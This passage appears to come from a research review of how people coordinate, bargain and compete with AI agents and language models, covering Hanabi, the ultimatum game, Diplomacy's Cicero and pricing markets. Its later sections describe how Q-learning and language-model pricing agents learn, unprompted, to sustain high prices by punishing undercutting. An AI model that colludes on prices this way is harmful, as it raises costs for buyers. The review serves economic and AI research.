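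In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training with varied partners often isn't enough for an agent to play reliably with strangers. They make some situations in the game off limits during training, so that the agent encounters many kinds of imperfect play, and report that this works well with human partners too. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses practice partners with limits on perception and movement based on human physiology. These partners play somewhat like real people, but vary less. Agents trained with them match the best alternatives when playing with other agents, but have not yet been tested with people. The planned test is also meant to show whether rankings based on play between agents also hold with human partners.

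For Hanabi, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a common test. They trained simulated humans on about 148,000 games from an online Hanabi site and kept them on a private server, so that nobody could train an agent against them. Developers get a small sample of the human games, and each agent plays 1,000 games with the simulated humans. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero. These are some of the average scores:

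| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | – |
| Training with a human model, small sample of games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Training with a human model, all the games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

Off-belief learning did best among the methods that used little or no human data. It starts with an agent that relies only on what the cards and hints literally reveal. A second agent learns to play well with the first, a third learns to play well with the second, and so on, up to the fourth level in this test. Any conventions build on the literal meaning of hints, which is presumably why a stranger can follow them.

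In Hanabi, Fictitious Co-Play did worse than training with a human model, the opposite of the result in Overcooked. It may need more practice partners in Hanabi, which allows many more conventions than Overcooked. The comparison is also rough because the researchers trained the Fictitious Co-Play agent only once.

The players in the data were also unusual. They all followed H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players on the site developed, and pairs in the published sample averaged 23.4 points. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs on the same site. An agent that does well on this test has shown that it can play with imitations of skilled players who share a system. Dizdarević and colleagues still want to test the simulated humans in games with real people.

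### A higher score without a better partner

People don't necessarily like the agent that helps them score the most. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a 2021 experiment by Siu and others suggested this for Hanabi. People rated the other-play agent poorly, although it scores well with other AI agents. Around the same time, other researchers noted that people still considered rule-based programs better teammates than learning agents, even though the learning agents had become slightly stronger players.

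In 2025, Siu and colleagues looked for the reasons by testing eight agents, from a program that moved at random to the best off-belief learner, with 241 people. They first measured how each agent played without humans, then compared these measurements with people's opinions of the agents. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Better predictors included how varied its actions were, how well it did with unrelated AI agents, and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card it knew to be playable.

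This is surprising because Hanabi players can't chat, so they have little besides results to judge a partner by. One explanation is that people see each move before they see the final score. If an agent's hint follows a convention they don't know, it looks like a blunder, even when it would have helped a partner who understood it. Siu and colleagues recommend that designers train agents to avoid moves that people may see as irrational. But their results are correlations, so they don't show that changing one of these features would make an agent more popular.

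In the cooking games, people's preferences matched their scores more closely. People scored highest with Fictitious Co-Play in one experiment and with PIP in another, and they also preferred those agents. The match was less close for TALENTS, which outscored both of its rivals but which people rated as more trustworthy than only one of them. An agent's usefulness may be easier to see in these games because a good partner visibly brings onions and keeps out of the way.

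### Language models and taking turns

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, rather than on millions of games against a copy of itself, so a stranger might find its choices easier to anticipate. Early results were mixed. For example, the version of ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues tested seldom picked the planet that most people chose.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models in many kinds of two-player game, each played for ten rounds. Each model's score was the share of the highest possible payoff that it earned. GPT-4 scored 87 per cent in games of the prisoner's dilemma type and 80 per cent in a group that includes the battle of the sexes. In that game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose the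 same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets anything.

People often solve this game by taking turns, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds. When GPT-4's partner alternated between the two events, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they met in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points, and its partner also earned less than 85.

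GPT-4 could correctly predict its partner's alternating choices from the fifth round onward, and from the third when it was only observing the game. Akata and colleagues therefore had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to take turns in the fifth round, and the two players met in 80 per cent of rounds.

The researchers also had 195 people play both the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma. They were told that they might face a human or an artificial agent, but all of them played with GPT-4, either the ordinary version or the version that predicted first. In the battle of the sexes, people coordinated more often with the version that predicted first and earned about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly with that version, but people's scores didn't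 change noticeably. People were also more likely to believe that the version that predicted first was human.

GPT-4 scored high in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was an unforgiving partner. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even if that player cooperated in every later round. This can be the best selfish strategy when both players know which round is the last, but it lowers their joint payoff. GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

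GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos described earlier, GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round and often didn't punish a defection. However, that game had no fixed last round, and players could cooperate without taking turns, so the experiment isn't a direct retest.

Hanabi is a harder test of newer models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 points playing with copies of themselves, compared with more than 20 for expert humans. Part of their difficulty was keeping track of the game. Four of the best models scored about 1 to 4 points lower when they had to work out for themselves what each player knew than when the game software told them.

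The models coped better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents do. All-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3 points, and all-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9. When Grok 3 Mini replaced one o4-mini player, the team scored between those averages, whereas the scores of agents trained by self-play often collapse when the agents are mixed. The comparison involved only two models, but the result is what we would expect if neither had developed a private code for the game.

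Unlike the agents in Overcooked, a language model can be told about a convention in words. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. In two-player games with their simulated humans, a description of the H-group conventions raised the model's average score from 5.4 to 9.9 points. With three players, the description made almost no difference, but the model's 14.6 points were still the best result among the methods with limited human data. Even with the description, the model evidently had trouble applying the conventions correctly for a whole game. Its median score in two-player games was zero, which means that at least half of those games ended in three mistakes.

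## How do people compete and bargain with AI opponents?

In a competition, a person's best move often depends on how far ahead the opponent thinks. Economists study this with the guessing game mentioned earlier, in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and names 33, two thirds of 50. A player who expects the others to reason that way names 22, two thirds of 33. Further steps lead to 15, then 10, and eventually to 0, the Nash equilibrium. Economists call these steps levels of strategic reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0 with 33, a level-2 player responds to level 1 with 22, and so on. (In a small group, a player's own number also pulls the average down, so the best replies are somewhat lower.)

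Reasoning further than everyone else doesn't always help a player win. If everyone else in a large group names 33, the target is about 22, and a player who names 0 is further from it than anyone else. Players therefore have to guess how far their opponents will reason.

### Expecting a machine to reason further

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, by Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes, reports an experiment in which 72 students played this game in groups of three, first with two other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose an average of 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, and just over a third chose higher ones, by about 7.

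Much of the difference came from students who chose zero, which three did against people and 11 did against the models. To find out what kind of students they were, the researchers used a two-player version of the game. With two players, the lower number always wins because it is always closer to two thirds of the average, so a player who chooses zero can't lose. The researchers counted 12 students as strong strategic reasoners because they spotted this at least once and passed two checks meant to rule out luck.

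These students seem to have named zero against the models more often than the rest did (roughly 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent), but the difference is only borderline significant. The published counts are also inconsistent. One passage implies that four of the 11 students who named zero were strong reasoners, and another implies six.

Six of the 11 said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four others expected cooperation, because three players who name the same number share the £3 prize. Any shared number would split the prize, but zero is the only one where no player could gain by choosing a different number. Cooperation is an odd thing to expect in this game, because the group earns £3 whatever the players choose.

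Everyone played against people first, so some students may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game came before the other games, which left the most room for such learning. Without that session, the gap in the averages shrinks to 4 points and could be due to chance, although zero is still about three times as common against the models.

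The students overestimated their opponents. When Barak and Costa-Gomes put the question to the two models, early versions now long out of date, both named 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both name 50. For example, a student who named 0 brought the average down to 33 and the target to 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

### Accepting less from a machine

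In the ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the responder refuses the offer. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) tested whether people are more willing to accept a bad offer from a machine than from a person. They first asked 100 people to rate how a typical person or an AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (by feeling) to 9 (by reason). The average rating was 4.3 for a person and 8.4 for an AI.

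Another 626 people then received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. Some read that the offer came from another participant, and others that it came from a recently developed AI. Of those who thought they faced an AI, 49 per cent accepted, compared with 38 per cent of those who thought they faced a person.

The researchers suggest that people become more calculating when they think their opponent is calculating. Participants who saw the proposer as driven by reason were more likely to accept. But they gave this view after deciding, so some may have called the proposer logical to justify taking 10 cents. People may also refuse low offers to punish greed, and not see a machine as greedy. The unequal split may also have bothered participants less if they assumed that nobody would collect the machine's 90 cents.

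The effect may also depend on the game having a single round. Fu, Hanaki and Wang cite a repeated ultimatum game in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people. In a repeated game, refusing an offer may teach the other player to offer more in later rounds.

Language models don't always play the ultimatum game as rationally as people expect. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that the models' choices depend on the stakes and on whether the opponent is a person or another AI. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a summary from BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, describes three patterns. Some models keep as much as they can and accept almost anything, some make and demand fair offers as people do, and some give away well over half. The models in this last group may not be generous,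 since Araujo and Uhlig conclude that their offers reflect the risk of refusal.

### Offers and counteroffers

Real bargaining usually allows a counteroffer. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points in up to three stages. The first player makes an offer, the second player can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first player can reject that and make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each new stage reduces the first player's points to 60 per cent of their value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

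If both players care only about their own points, the solution comes from working backwards:

- In the third stage, the first player can keep practically all 100 points, which two delays have reduced to 36 (0.6 × 0.6 × 100).
- In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer 60, which is worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The second player keeps 40, worth 16.
- In the first stage, the first player can therefore offer 16 and keep 84.

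Participants played ten rounds, either with each other or with GPT-5.4, which had received only the rules of the game. In a third group, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay.

| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People who accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
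| Rounds that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Person's points after making the first offer | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's points after receiving the first offer | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

Almost nobody offered as little as 16. People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and their average offer didn't change when the AI had a human beneficiary. The beneficiary did affect how people responded to the AI's offers. They refused only 3 of its 126 low offers when a refusal might cost somebody money. Fu and colleagues suggest that people who move first mostly think strategically because their position is so strong, while those who receive an offer decide directly whether to hurt the beneficiary.

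People accepted low offers from humans and from the ordinary AI at nearly the same rate. GPT-5.4's first offer was exactly 40 in 253 of 260 cases, whereas people's offers varied widely. People who bargained with each other reported more anger and disappointment than those who bargained with AI, and more of them said they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers.

People earned about 46 points a round against the ordinary AI and 45 against each other, averaged over both roles. Those who moved first earned more against the AI than against another person, while those who moved second earned slightly less. These estimates are rough because each group had only 26 people.

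### Equal gains from different kinds of trade

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2025) compares people and machines in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another. If the first player gives the second a blue chip in exchange for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

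Players take turns proposing trades, three times each, and keep whatever value they have added to their chips. First 216 people played the game, then groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game, played from the same starting positions. A Bayesian agent starts with every possible set of values for the other players and rules out those that don't fit their decisions. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the probability that somebody accepts, so it prefers a 30 per cent chance of gaining $2 to a 90 per cent chance of gaining 50 cents.

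Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the most it could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off. With three colours, people reached 59 per cent of this maximum and GPT-4o reached 62 per cent. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45 per cent, depending on the number of colours. Both language models date from 2024.

People and GPT-4o got almost the same total from very different trades. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and more often proposed trades that left them worse off. Other copies of the model usually accepted, but a model that had given its chips away early sometimes had too few left to make a better trade later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused.

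The researchers interpreted people's one-for-one swaps as a sign of fairness. In a later survey, many participants mentioned fairness or mutual benefit, although twice as many answers mentioned profit. But swapping equal numbers of chips isn't necessarily fair in value, and people may also have liked such swaps because they are easy to calculate.

People never traded with machines in this experiment, so the similar totals don't show what a person would earn against GPT-4o. If the model made a person the same generous offers, the person could take most of the gain while the total stayed the same. The Bayesian agents might do worse with people than with each other, because they assume that an opponent will accept any profitable trade, as their copies do, and a person might refuse an unfair one.

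Qian and colleagues expect that people may bargain harder if they learn that a model gives in easily. They also worry that people who often face very demanding agents may stop making fair offers.

### Alliance and rivalry in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Because the powers start out roughly equal, a player needs allies to get ahead, but only one player can win, so alliances eventually break down.

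In 2022, Meta's AI agent Cicero played the game Diplomacy against people in ordinary English. It combines a program that plans moves with a language model that writes messages to fit the plan. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. These results don't show whether it did well because of its messages or its moves.

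In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Unlike the league players, these participants knew they would face a machine. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also ended with more supply centres on average than people, whichever power it played.

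In another 180 games, all the players were copies of Cicero, and only some could send messages. The most helpful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero evidently doesn't need to talk to copies of itself, but talking might matter more with people, whose plans are harder to work out.

The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the moves each player planned before the negotiations with the player's final moves. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the other player adopted it without having planned it. People's suggestions persuaded other people 21 per cent of the time, while Cicero's persuaded people 11 per cent of the time. Cicero's lower rate may partly reflect poor arguments, but people also became fairly good at recognizing Cicero during a game and may have discounted advice from a machine.

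People thought that 14 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7 per cent of messages from other people. But by the researchers' automatic measure, Cicero broke its commitments to people less often (0.8 per cent of messages) than people broke theirs to Cicero (1.2 per cent). Only about half of the cases this measure flagged were real, so it is weak evidence that Cicero was more honest than people, but it does not support the idea that Cicero lied twice as often.

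Players also marked their own lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied 273 times to Cicero and 45 times to other people, and divide both counts by all the messages people sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. They lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and about 2 per cent of their messages to each other. The researchers think people lied more to Cicero because they didn't expect it to hold a grudge.

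### When it helps to treat a machine as rational

In a single ultimatum game over a dollar, a responder who accepts a machine's 10-cent offer because they see it as a calculation is 10 cents better off than if they reject it. But if many people do this, a company has reason to make worse offers. Assuming everyone accepts an even split, a proposer earns more by keeping 90 cents than by splitting the dollar evenly once 56 per cent of people accept the 10 cents (50/90). When the offer came from a supposed AI, 49 per cent already accepted it.

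For a person making the offer, it can be costly to assume that the machine cares only about its own payoff. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to respond 100 times to every possible opening offer. When it refused, it usually offered 60 points back, which were worth 36 to the person after the delay. From these figures we can estimate what each offer would earn:

| Offer to the AI | Chance of acceptance | Person's average points |
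|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very low | About 36 |
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |

People in the experiment opened by offering GPT-5.4 38 points on average, which was close to the best they could do. The game-theoretic solution is to offer 16, but a person who did so would earn about 25 points less than one who offered 38. GPT-5.4's counteroffer of 60 is exactly what that solution prescribes, but it leaves the AI with only 16 points after the delay, so by the same logic it should have accepted any opening offer above 16. People also hadn't expected GPT-5.4 to bargain purely for its own gain, and predicted more generous opening offers than it made.

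As responders, the same people would have done better if they had thought only of their points. Whenever they refused an opening offer from the ordinary AI, their counteroffer left them with less than they had turned down, even if the AI accepted it.

Commercial agents may be harder to deal with, because companies can tune them to get better terms. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Jin in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An opening price can be accurate as a prediction of what the customer will pay, but that doesn't give the customer a reason to accept it. Vijayakumar and colleagues similarly warn in *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, a summary for policymakers, that merely believing AI is rational may lead people to defer to it against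 their own interests.

A supply-chain experiment by Chen and Huang, which Fu and colleagues also describe, provides some evidence of such losses. Human retailers negotiated wholesale prices with language models acting as suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers, the models obtained higher prices at the retailers' expense.

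## When do people and pricing algorithms keep prices high together?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether pricing algorithms make it easier for sellers to keep prices high. Adding one algorithm to a market with two human sellers raised prices in one experiment and appeared to lower them in another. In a third, prices were lower when sellers had access to an algorithm that was very good at colluding.

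### How an algorithm learns to punish undercutting

Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simulated pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. Their algorithms used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) repeated the exercise in a market simple enough to show what the algorithms had learned. This market is a version of the price game from the beginning of the report, with 60 buyers who will each pay up to 4 for one unit. The sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price.

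A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for each combination of prices in the last round and a column for each price the algorithm could charge now, so with two sellers it has 36 rows and six columns. Each cell estimates how much the algorithm will earn, now and later, by charging that price in that situation. The estimates start out as random numbers, and after every round the algorithm updates the one it has just used:

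new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α determines how much a single round counts, and δ is the discount factor, which Werner set at 0.95. The algorithm often tries prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. No term in the formula refers to collusion or to a rival.

The most successful algorithms learned to charge 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and to charge 1 otherwise. A seller that undercuts by charging 3 earns 180 in that round instead of 120. Both sellers then charge 1 for one round, earning 30 each, before returning to 4. Over the first two rounds, the undercutter's discounted earnings are 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5, compared with 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234 if it had stayed at 4. The algorithm therefore ends up with a lower estimate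 for undercutting than for staying at 4.

Punishing is also in the other seller's interest. Once the undercutter has dropped to 1, the other seller would sell nothing at 4 and prolong the low prices, whereas charging 1 earns 30 and brings both sellers back to 4. Game theorists know this strategy from the prisoner's dilemma as win-stay, lose-shift.

Pairs of these algorithms ended up charging an average price of 3.97. In 81 per cent of the simulated two-seller markets, they had learned strategies that made undercutting unprofitable. Prices in the remaining markets must have been nearly as high, apparently only because the algorithms there had not discovered that undercutting would be profitable.

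These figures come from learning settings that Werner selected because they produced a profitable algorithm that was hard to exploit. A firm would presumably select its software in a similar way. But across all the settings he tried, 53 per cent of the strategies learned in three-seller markets were simply to charge the competitive price rather than collude.

Q-learning is also slow. Werner considered an algorithm fully trained only when its preferred price in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, those rounds alone would take more than 11 years. A firm would therefore have to train such an algorithm in a simulated market before using it in a real one. In his experiment, Werner likewise finished training the algorithms before they competed with people.

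### One algorithm among human sellers

The experiment's 313 participants played three repeated games. They knew which sellers were algorithms but not what strategy the algorithms followed. Another participant received each algorithm's profits, so undercutting an algorithm cost that person money. The table gives the average market price, where the market price is the lowest price offered in a round.

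| Sellers | Two-seller markets | Three-seller markets |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

In two-seller markets, replacing one person with an algorithm made no clear difference to the price, while replacing both raised it almost to the maximum. In three-seller markets, a single algorithm seems to have lowered the price, but the drop was only borderline significant.

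Human sellers kept prices higher as they gained experience. Between the first and the last game, the average price rose from 2.14 to 2.84 among pairs of people and from 1.57 to 2.40 among groups of three. By the last game, three people kept prices about as high as three algorithms did. Two people still priced well below two algorithms, even in an additional experiment with six games instead of three.

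The number of sellers matters partly because the algorithm's punishment is enough to deter repeated undercutting when there are two sellers but not when there are three. A person who has worked out the strategy can undercut with a price of 3, match the punishment price of 1, and undercut again as soon as the algorithm returns to 4. Against one algorithm, this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, compared with 120 from staying at 4. Against two algorithms, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, while staying at 4 earns only 80 because three sellers share the buyers.

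People responded only partly to this difference. Werner estimates that 29 per cent exploited the algorithms in this way in both kinds of market, although doing so raised their profits in only one of them. The share who always cooperated was 61 per cent with one algorithm and 48 per cent with two.

When two people faced one algorithm, they first had to coordinate with each other. The algorithm returns to a price of 4 only after all three sellers have charged 1 or all three have charged 4. If one person tries to restore the high price and the other does not, the algorithm keeps charging 1. Most of these groups settled at the competitive price.

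Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, also put one algorithm in a market with two people, and found the opposite. Their sellers could charge only 100 or 60. If all three charged 100, each earned 800, but a seller who alone charged 60 earned 1,440 while the others earned nothing. The algorithm played a version of tit-for-tat. It charged 100 in the first round, and in each later round it charged 100 with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had done so in the previous round.

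Some of the 309 participants knew whether their market included an algorithm, while the others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. The table shows how often sellers, including the algorithm, chose the high price in the last of three games, excluding the opening and closing rounds.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an algorithm | 28% | 38% |
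| That there was an even chance of one | 22% | 51% |

The algorithm clearly increased cooperation overall in the second and third games. But when the researchers compared the two rows separately, the effect was significant only where people were unsure whether an algorithm was present.

If one person charges the high price and the other does not, the tit-for-tat algorithm has a 50 per cent chance of charging the high price. Win-stay, lose-shift drops to the competitive price and stays there until everyone charges the same price. A person who tries to raise the price therefore gets some help only from tit-for-tat. Having only two prices to choose from probably also made agreement easier.

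A more sophisticated algorithm may be no better at colluding with people. Werner also tested markets in which one person faced two algorithms that punished for longer and that the person could not profitably exploit. Prices were lower than with win-stay, lose-shift, perhaps because people found the more complex strategies harder to understand.

### Who would want to use such an algorithm?

In the tit-for-tat experiment, participants who received the algorithm's profits earned less than their rivals in all three games. When the other two sellers had charged different prices, the algorithm chose the high price half the time, while people did so 26 per cent of the time. A seller who charges the high price sells nothing if another seller charges the low one. The algorithm therefore bore more than its share of the cost of keeping prices up, and Normann and Sternberg conclude that no firm would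 want to be the first to adopt it.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let some sellers choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. They used the same two-seller market and win-stay, lose-shift algorithm as Werner. A third of the 300 participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole repeated game, and the last third could ask for its recommendations and override them in any round. Participants saw how well the algorithm had done in the earlier experiment and practised against it before the first of five games.

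| What sellers could do | Average price, first game | Average price, last game |
|---|---|---|
| Set their own prices only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Hand over pricing for the whole game | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Get recommendations and override them | 2.09 | 2.22 |

On average, 53 per cent of sellers let the algorithm set their prices when the decision was binding, and about 82 per cent used the algorithm when they could override it. Use of the algorithm declined over the five games in both groups.

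When both sellers let the algorithm set their prices, they charged 4 in every round and earned 120 each. When only one did, that seller earned 57 a round on average and the other earned 95. When neither did, each earned 50. On average, then, a seller earned more with the algorithm whatever the other seller chose. But in about a third of the markets with one algorithm, the person repeatedly undercut it and joined in the punishment. The algorithm's owner earned 21 a round in those markets, compared with 90 in the rest of the markets with one algorithm.

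This kind of undercutting also reduced the undercutters' own earnings, as calculated earlier. Normann and colleagues think these participants knew from practising against the algorithm that cooperation was more profitable, but undercut because they wanted to beat their opponent. That explanation fits poorly with the stag hunt described earlier, where few people gave up money to outscore a machine. Alternatively, some participants may have noticed the 180 points from a successful undercut without working out that the average over two rounds was only 105.

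Prices were lowest when both sellers turned down the algorithm and set prices themselves, even lower than among sellers who were never offered one. The people who turned it down may have been more competitive to begin with. Many also started by undercutting their rival to find out whether the rival was using the algorithm, which could make a human rival less cooperative for the rest of the game.

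### Recommendations that sellers can ignore

Sellers in the group that received recommendations did not always follow them. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, they often charged less. When it recommended 1 as a punishment, they charged more in roughly a third to two fifths of cases. Charging 2 or 3 softened the punishment but made it last longer, because this algorithm recommends 4 again only after both sellers have charged 1.

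*Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) compared a strict pricing algorithm with a soft one. In each market, three people sold to 30 buyers at prices from 1 to 10. All three received the same price recommendation, which they were free to ignore. Both algorithms began by recommending 10. If anyone charged less, the strict algorithm recommended 1 for the next three rounds. The soft algorithm instead recommended the lowest price charged, and returned to 10 once all three charged the same price.

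If all three sellers charge 10, each earns 100. A seller who charges 9 earns 270, a gain of 170. Under the strict algorithm, everyone then earns 10 instead of 100 in each of the next three rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth about 244, so undercutting doesn't pay. Two rounds of punishment would cost the undercutter about 167, slightly less than the gain. Under the soft algorithm, the others match the price of 9 for one round, in which each seller earns 90, and then all return to 10. The undercutter gains 170 and loses about 10.

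Each version had 54 participants in six groups of nine, who played with different members of their group in each game. These are the average market prices in the lowest, middle and highest of the six groups:

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| Strict algorithm | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |
| Soft algorithm | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |

The soft algorithm lowered prices because sellers kept undercutting its recommendations and it kept lowering them in response. The strict algorithm made no difference to prices on average but widened the range of outcomes. It appears to have lowered prices in markets where participants described themselves as unwilling to punish unfair behaviour. Hunold and Werner found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of a small number of groups, so it needs confirmation.

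Across both algorithms, sellers charged 3.55 less than recommended when the recommendation was 10 and 1.77 more when it was lower. As in the other experiment, they did not fully follow either the collusive price or the punishment. An algorithm's strategy for collusion can be sound and still fail if people follow only parts of it.

### Writing the rule in advance

Many online sellers use software that lets them set simple rules, such as matching a rival's price or undercutting it by a fixed amount. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard modelled on these products and had 966 people use it in pairs. Each seller chose a starting price and two rules, one for when they had just made the sale and one for when their rival had. The rules then ran for 50 rounds without further human decisions. Prices could range from 2 to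 10, and the cheaper seller sold one unit per round. After each of five games, the sellers saw the results and could change their rules.

All participants could build the same rules, but some got additional help:

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| A chatbot that gave neutral advice | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that reinforced it | 4.15 |
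| The warning and three ready-made strategies | 4.26 |
| The warning and a one-click tit-for-tat strategy | 5.28 |

A short warning raised prices, and the button raised them much further. The text accompanying the button explained that both sellers would earn more if both used tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10. With the button, 40 per cent of the strategies were some form of tit-for-tat, compared with 8 per cent when sellers had no help.

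Access to a chatbot made little difference. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and a quarter to a third of the participants with access never sent it a message. A newer model with more persuasive advice might have a larger effect.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also calculated what would happen if only one of the two sellers had seen a given dashboard. They took the strategies that participants wrote for the first game and matched them with those of sellers who had no help. Strategies written with the one-click button still raised the price, but by only 0.63, about a third of the effect in the actual experiment. The rest presumably came from both sellers having the same button. (The comparison is approximate because the main result covers all five games.)

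These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which a collusive algorithm led to lower prices. One important difference is that both sellers on the dashboard had committed to a rule for 50 rounds, so neither could test the rival's program by hand and then exploit it. In the other experiment, pairs in which both sellers handed over their pricing held the price at 4 throughout, and the problems began when at least one seller kept control of pricing. The dashboard pairs also stayed together for all five games, while sellers in the other experiment met a new rival each game and had less reason to preserve good relations.

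### Language models that set prices

Pricing algorithms that learn a table of numbers need long training, but a language model can start from a description of the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. They also reported that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

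Hillenbrand and colleagues gave language models the same dashboard as their human participants and told them to maximise their own profit. The researchers ran two of the models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 (both released in February 2026), with and without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. When each model played against a copy of itself, GLM-5 with reasoning reached higher prices than any group of people, including those with the one-click button, while Llama 3.3's prices stayed below those of the people who had no help. The reasoning models mostly chose some form of tit-for-tat with a high starting price, while the others more often chose to undercut.

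The self-play experiments showed that copies coordinate more easily, so the researchers also paired the five versions in every combination. The average price fell to 3.55, about the same as between people without help. So collusion among these models was fragile when the other seller might be a different model, at least if some of them tended to undercut.

Mixing models may not be enough to prevent high prices, however. When both models in a pair used reasoning, the average was 5.20, similar to the result for people with the one-click button. But there were only 15 such pairs, and ten of them again matched a model with its own copy. The other five pairs are too few to show how sellers with different advanced models would behave.

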